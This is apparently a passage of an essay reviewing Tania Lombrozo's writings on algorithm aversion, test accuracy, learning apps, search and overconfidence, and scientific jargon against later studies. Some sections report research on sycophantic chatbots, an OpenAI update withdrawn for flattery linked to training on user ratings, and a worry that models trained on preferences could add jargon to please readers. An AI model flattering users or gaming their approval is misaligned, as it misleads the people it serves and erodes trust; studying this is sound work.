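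In another experiment, 177 people read about a man called Alex making an important decision. Half read that Alex thought it extremely important for the decision to reflect his true self, and half read that he thought this not important at all. When authenticity mattered to Alex, support for relying on intuition was 1.36 points higher on a seven-point scale. Support for following an AI's recommendation was 1.70 points lower, but support for following a human expert's was also lower, by 1.50 points. A further experiment with 526 people found the same pattern for decisions about romance, charity and investment.

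The human expert lost nearly as much support as the AI, so most of this is reluctance to let anyone else decide. That supports Lombrozo's doubt about the word "aversion," but not the idea that people simply think their own algorithm is better. People seem to see some decisions as a way to express who they are, and a more accurate forecast would not change that.

This explanation has limits, because the decisions were imaginary and the MBA task was quite different. Predicting a stranger's grades for a dollar doesn't express a person's true self, so overconfidence is a more likely reason that people preferred their own forecasts in that task.

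### Two tests that are both 99% accurate

Comparing a person with a model also requires a measure of error, and in *Beware Of 'Accuracy'* (March 2017) Lombrozo argued that a single accuracy figure is a bad one. Adam Frank had just written on the blog about a medical test that was "80 percent accurate," and she was teaching the same mathematics at Berkeley. A test can give a healthy person a positive result (a false positive) or a sick person a negative one (a false negative). Her example for students was a pregnancy test advertised as 99% accurate. A buyer can't tell from that figure which mistake to expect.

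Suppose that 10,000 people take a test for a condition that 200 of them have. Here are two tests that each give the right answer for 9,900 people:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people with a positive result | 195 | 105 |
| Sick people with a negative result | 5 | 95 |
| Healthy people with a positive result | 95 | 5 |
| Healthy people with a negative result | 9,705 | 9,795 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 67% | 95% |

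Both tests are 99% accurate, but Test B misses nearly half of the sick people. Test A misses almost none, but it falsely alarms 95 healthy people. A test that told everybody they were healthy would be 98% accurate but useless.

Bayes' theorem, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, does this counting with probabilities. Using it requires knowing how common the condition is and how often each kind of error occurs. Frank's 80% referred only to the chance that a sick person tests positive. If the test also gave a false positive to 20% of healthy people, 160 sick people and 1,960 healthy people out of the same 10,000 would test positive. A person who tested positive would then have only about an 8% chance of having the condition.

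Lombrozo's other main reason was that the two errors can have very different consequences. A false positive may lead only to a second test, while a false negative can leave a dangerous illness untreated. More speculatively, she extended the terms to politics. Citing a massacre that never happened would be a false positive, and failing to mention meetings with Russian ambassadors would be a false negative. This comparison is looser than the medical one because nobody can count how often a politician had the chance to make each kind of error.

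She didn't apply the point to algorithm aversion, but it matters there too. Dietvorst and colleagues paid people according to the size of their errors, so anyone who bet on the worse forecaster could expect to lose money. A real admissions officer may care more about turning away an excellent applicant than about admitting a weak one. Preferring human judgment would be reasonable if a model with a smaller average error made more of the mistakes the officer most wants to avoid, as it could. The officer would have to count each kind of mistake separately to find out whether it did.

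### Tools, teachers and tricksters

Lombrozo thought people were judging learning apps by the wrong standard. In *Technology Can Be A Tool, A Teacher, A Trickster* (July 2017), she observed that engineers usually try to fit technology to people. Early speech recognition made users talk slowly and exaggerate their sounds, while later systems adapted to the way people already spoke. A language app, however, is meant to change its user. A device that translates Mandarin may be convenient, but it won't teach the language to someone who wants to learn it.

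The best way to learn is often not the easiest or the most satisfying at the time. Psychologists use the term "desirable difficulty" for a feature that makes learning harder now but improves later performance. Lombrozo concluded that users' ratings and first impressions are a poor way to judge a learning app, just as student evaluations alone are a poor way to judge a teacher. People should instead want to know how their future selves would review the app.

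Roediger and Karpicke had shown the problem in *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006). Some students read a passage in four study periods, while others read it in one and then tried three times to recall it. Five minutes later, the students who had kept reading remembered 83% of the passage and those who had tested themselves remembered 71%. After a week, the figures were 40% and 61%. Yet the students who kept reading had been more confident that they would remember the passage. Ratings collected by an app at the end of the lesson would therefore have favored rereading.

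Lombrozo's "tricksters" are apps that manipulate users, at their own request, into changing their behavior. Posture sensors and weight-loss programs are examples. People use them when good intentions have failed, and she gave her own slouching and second cookies as examples of such failures.

### AI tutors and flattering chatbots

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment that effectively tested the essay's argument. Nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practiced mathematics with their usual materials, with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, or with a tutor version. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, but the tutor version had teachers' notes on each problem and instructions to give hints rather than answers. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

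During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the ordinary chatbot's users scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI. The tutor's users did about as well as that group, so the safeguards prevented most of the harm but didn't produce a measurable gain. Judged by practice scores alone, both tools would have seemed very successful.

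The essay's warning about immediate impressions holds up well for chatbots. But Lombrozo sorted technologies by purpose, separating translators from language apps, and a chatbot can serve as either. The same program can explain an equation or just solve it, and a tired student chooses between the two when they least want to face the difficulty.

Her proposed judges may also be less reliable than she hoped. After the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor overestimated how well they had done. A future self who never finds out what was lost will still rate the app well. The exam detected the harm because students took it without help, and their results could be compared with those of students who had never had the chatbot.

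Flattery makes this problem worse. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who got flattering responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that flattering chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain. People enjoyed these chatbots more and tended to see them as unbiased.

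Lombrozo's tricksters manipulated people toward goals those people had chosen, like sitting up straight. Nobody in these experiments had asked for flattery, and most would probably have said they wanted honest advice. Lombrozo also treated ratings only as a way to evaluate a finished product, whereas AI companies use them to train their models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the problem.

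## Easy knowledge and the public understanding of science

"The brain in your pocket," a paper by psychologists at the University of Waterloo in Canada, prompted news headlines in March 2015 with the advice to "stop relying on your smartphone to think for you." Lombrozo replied that week in *Easy Knowledge Can Be A Dangerous Thing (Maybe)*. She pointed out that the studies had not shown that phones make people think less. She suspected a different harm, that people who can look anything up may lose track of how much they know.

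### Smartphones and lazy thinking

In three studies, the Waterloo psychologists asked people how they used their smartphones and gave them reasoning problems on which a quick answer is often wrong. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People who said they often used their phones to look things up did worse on the reasoning problems.

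The psychologists checked two simple explanations for the result. If weak reasoners exaggerated all their phone use, they should also have reported using their phones more for social media and entertainment, but neither use was related to reasoning. A tendency to get bored didn't explain the result either.

Lombrozo saw four remaining possibilities. Looking things up may make people lazy thinkers, as the headlines claimed. It may do that and still be an improvement, if a lazy thinker with a phone gets more answers right than a careful thinker without one. People who already avoid mental effort may use their phones more. Or some people may be bad at choosing how to approach a question, so they trust their intuition on tricky problems and rely too much on their phones for information.

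A correlation can't show which of these is right, and the researchers did not say it could. One of them, Gordon Pennycook, said in the University of Waterloo's *Heavy smartphone use linked to lower intelligence* that whether smartphones reduce intelligence is "still an open question".

Lombrozo herself hypothesized that easy knowledge harms calibration, the match between what people think they know and what they do know. People with poor calibration would search for things they could have worked out and fail to notice when their first answer needed checking. To test this, researchers need to have some people search and others not, then compare each group's confidence with its knowledge.

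### What searching does to confidence

In nine experiments published in 2015, Fisher, Goddu and Keil studied how searching the internet affects confidence. People who had searched online for explanations then rated themselves better able to answer questions on unrelated topics than people who had not searched. In further experiments, the effect persisted when both groups had seen the same content for the same amount of time. The results suggested that people were mistaking information they could find for information they knew.

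But Fisher and colleagues did not ask participants to answer the questions, so they could not show that anyone was overconfident. In *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*, Mattes and Pieschl (2022) asked 166 people to explain things like how tornadoes form, sometimes with the internet and sometimes without. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and two raters who did not know who had used the internet scored the answers from 0 to 7.

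Before writing, people overestimated their scores by 0.25 points without the internet and 0.60 with it. Afterwards, the figures were 0.25 and 0.55. These differences are small, less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and are statistically significant only because the test was one-sided. People also judged themselves more accurately once they had seen the raters' scoring guide, so some of the apparent overconfidence may have been disagreement about what a good explanation must include.

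*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) reports four experiments that replicated the basic result. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. In *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*, Hamilton and Qi found that easier searches made people more confident in their own knowledge.

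*Information without knowledge* is the best match for Lombrozo's hypothesis. In its five experiments, people studied for a quiz by either searching online for the material or receiving the same material directly. The searchers did worse on the quiz but were at least as confident that they had mastered the material. So searching hurt calibration, as Lombrozo predicted, but it also hurt learning, which her hypothesis did not cover. The experiments measured the effect of a few searches, while Lombrozo was writing about people who search all the time.

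A related finding has held up less well. In 2011, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner reported that hard general knowledge questions make people think of computers and search engines. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a failed 2018 replication. Sparrow objected that the replication had shown the same words several times. A later attempt, *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, also did not confirm the finding. These failures cast doubt on the idea that people think of Google whenever they are stuck, but they don't bear on the experiments about confidence.

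Chatbots make knowledge even easier to get. The Turkish students who learned less with an ordinary chatbot and did not notice showed the poor calibration Lombrozo had in mind, although they were practicing mathematics rather than looking up facts.

The philosophers Carter and Gordon (2017), in *What is Google Doing to Us?*, argue that some of this apparent confusion isn't a mistake. They rely on Andy Clark and David Chalmers's principle that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job we would count as thinking if it happened inside the head. Someone who keeps everything in a phone and consults it as others consult their memory may really know what is in it.

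This is plausible for a person's own notes, but less plausible for a topic the person has never looked up, which is what Fisher and colleagues asked about. It also doesn't justify the overconfidence in Mattes and Pieschl's study, where people overrated the answers they wrote while using the internet.

### Other people's heads

Carter and Gordon also tell the story of Calvisius Sabinus, a Roman who thought himself cultured because his slaves had memorized epic poetry for him. Most people rely on others' knowledge more sensibly. In *Storing Information In Other People's Heads* (May 2015), Lombrozo described a "division of cognitive labor." Patients don't need to know which medicine treats which illness if their doctor does, and the doctor doesn't need to know about tropical foot fungi if a specialist does. But both have to know whom to ask.

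Lombrozo, Daniel Wilkenfeld and Dillon Plunkett suspected that people keep track of this partly through the words "know" and "understand." In one experiment, participants read about Edward, a student who learns that an asteroid impact killed the dinosaurs but can't say how. Participants were fairly willing to say that Edward knew why the dinosaurs died out, but less willing to say that he understood why. When Edward knew almost nothing, or a great deal, they were about equally willing to say either.

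In another study, participants read about people who knew varying amounts about why an omega had appeared on a computer screen. They then said how likely they would be to consult each person about something else to do with computers. Their ratings of each person's understanding predicted these answers better than their ratings of the person's knowledge. People seem to take understanding as a sign that someone can answer related questions.

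People can be less strict when judging their own understanding. In *What You Really Know About Bicycles* (July 2015), Lombrozo described Rebecca Lawson's research on bicycles, which most people think they understand. In one study, 40% of participants made at least one mistake when choosing the right frame, pedal position or chain position from four pictures. In another, 43% chose the wrong picture of the chain. One of the wrong pictures showed the chain running around both wheels, which would make the bicycle impossible to steer.

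Many of the participants in the first study were psychology students who rarely cycled, and people who knew more about bicycles did better, though they still made mistakes. The errors alone don't prove that people overestimated their knowledge, because someone can choose the wrong chain and know it was a guess. The evidence for overestimation comes from Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who found that people think they understand everyday objects such as toilets and helicopters better than they do, and called this the "illusion of explanatory depth." They suggested that people mistake knowing what a thing does for knowing how it works. For example, a cyclist knows that pushing the pedals turns the wheels but may never have asked what connects them.

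### Knowing science and understanding it

Edward would get the dinosaur question right on a multiple-choice test, and surveys of scientific literacy often consist of such questions. Lombrozo's *Scientific Literacy: It's Not (Just) About The Facts* (September 2015) discusses a Pew Research Center survey in which 3,278 American adults answered an average of 7.9 out of 12 questions correctly. Most (86%) knew that the earth's core is its hottest layer, but only 34% knew that water boils at a lower temperature at high altitudes. In an earlier survey by Jon Miller, 37% agreed that humans developed from earlier animals, and 53% thought the earliest humans had lived alongside dinosaurs.

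Lombrozo asked whether such questions measure literacy, since official definitions emphasize abilities such as finding answers and predicting natural events. In her later essay *What's Your (Epistemic) Relationship To Science?* (2017), she discussed a paper by Joanna Huxster and colleagues that separates knowledge from understanding. They say that understanding a subject requires grasping how its facts fit together, well enough to draw new conclusions from new information, so a single fact can be known but not understood in this sense.

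Huxster and colleagues then checked whether researchers make this distinction. Of the 67 papers that the journal *Public Understanding of Science* published in 2014, one explicitly defined understanding in a way that fit the team's definition and six did so implicitly. Another 47 were unclear. Among 350 papers from 2010 to 2015, the team found three that claimed to measure understanding and judged that only one clearly did. Lombrozo did not take this as a criticism of the field, because understanding is hard to test and researchers may have good reasons to study attitudes or beliefs instead.

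Another problem with the survey question about human evolution, Dan Kahan argued, is that it measures whether people are religious rather than scientifically literate. In a 2012 study, he and his colleagues had found that people with more scientific literacy or better number skills were not more worried about climate change. People's views depended much more on the values of the communities they identified with.

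Lombrozo replied that identity may be part of scientific literacy. If literacy means using science to make decisions, it matters whether people regard science as an authority on the question. This is a reasonable point about decisions, but it changes what the survey measures. A person could explain natural selection well and still reject it, and the survey would not distinguish them from someone who had never heard of it.

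Kahan's results also make it harder to accept Lombrozo's 2017 suggestion that scientific understanding could help people resist fake news. So do failed replications of a well-known 2013 study. Fernbach and colleagues had reported that people became more moderate about a policy after trying to explain how it works, which exposed gaps in their understanding. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* lists two later papers that failed to replicate this, one of them in three attempts.

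In *Understanding and Trusting Science*, Slater, Huxster and Bresticker propose that scientific literacy should mean understanding how science works rather than knowing particular facts. Lombrozo had studied a similar idea with Anastasia Thanukos and Michael Weisberg in 2008. They found that university students who better understood how science works were more likely to accept evolution.

Like the smartphone findings, this result was a correlation. Learning how science works may lead students to accept evolution, but students who already accept it may also be more willing to learn how science works. Religious upbringing could affect both. In a June 2015 post in WNYC's archive, Lombrozo noted that religious upbringing predicts beliefs about evolution well.

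### Jargon that nobody notices

Even people who want to learn about science can misunderstand it when scientists use words differently than they do. In *The Dangers Of Hidden Jargon In Communicating Science* (June 2017), Lombrozo argued that the most dangerous jargon looks like ordinary language. For example, a "statistically significant" result may be unimportant, such as a finding that kindergarteners are taller than snails are long.

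She called some jargon "double-masked" because she thought experts also failed to recognize it as jargon. One of her two examples was "cause." Experimenters usually use the word to mean that changing one thing changes another. In everyday speech, saying that a drunk driver caused an accident also assigns blame, and saying that yeast makes bread rise suggests a mechanism. A scientist who reports a cause may not realize that readers will take it to mean more than the experiment showed.

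Her other example was "know." Philosophers generally agree that nobody can know something false, but people readily say that everyone knew stress caused ulcers until two doctors proved otherwise. Lombrozo admitted that some experts might dispute both examples. Five months later, in her essay on Huxster's paper, she used the philosophers' meaning, though she explained it.

For *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025), Cruz and Lombrozo ran nine experiments with 6,698 people on jargon that is easy to notice. One question was why some candy gives off light when crushed. One explanation was circular, only restating what it should explain: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." Other versions mentioned colliding "charged leptons," either added to the plain text or replacing part of it.

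The first three experiments used circular, minimal and complete explanations. The table shows how much jargon changed people's ratings on 7-point scales:

| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing plain words | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10* | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02* | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
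| Complete | −0.08* | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

*Not statistically significant.

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo think that people notice when a plain explanation has a gap, but assume that an unfamiliar technical term fills it. Participants did think the circular explanations had fewer gaps when they contained jargon. Invented words such as "dryholysis" had the same effect, so people can't have been learning anything from the terms. Lombrozo's summary, in Horizons' *Specialist jargon hides trivialities* (2025), was that "jargon can support illusions of understanding."

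Trying to explain something reduces this illusion, as it reduces the illusion of explanatory depth. In one experiment, 512 people read circular explanations and then wrote their own. Afterwards, their satisfaction fell by 0.42 points for the explanations containing jargon and rose by 0.13 for the plain ones.

Cruz and Lombrozo expected people who had read jargon to overestimate how good their own explanations would seem to others, but people in every condition underestimated this. In a later, unplanned analysis, they looked at people who had read jargon but did not use it in their own explanations. These people's confidence before writing was almost unrelated to the ratings other people gave their explanations, and their confidence after writing was only weakly correlated with those ratings (0.16).

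These experiments didn't test hidden jargon, so Lombrozo's main claim in 2017 remains plausible but lacks direct evidence. They are evidence against her assumption that visible jargon is fairly harmless. She had imagined an expert using technical terms with her grandfather, who would ask what they meant. Someone reading an article can't ask, and may assume that the terms make sense to somebody.

That assumption can be reasonable. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that jargon can stand in for knowledge that other people have, which is how the division of cognitive labor is supposed to work. In their first three experiments, jargon also made people more inclined to consult an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true.

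Defining jargon may not be enough to make it harmless. *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* describes an experiment with 650 people in which jargon made scientific information harder to process even when it was defined. Jargon also affected how strongly people identified with the scientific community, which in turn affected how interested in science they said they were. If Lombrozo was right that identity influences whether people listen to scientists, this effect on identity could matter more than people misunderstanding a word.

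Cruz and Lombrozo also worry that a language model trained to give explanations people like could learn to add jargon, because people find poor explanations more satisfying when they contain it. They did not test any models, but their experiments suggest that readers would have trouble noticing the problem until they tried to explain the answer themselves.
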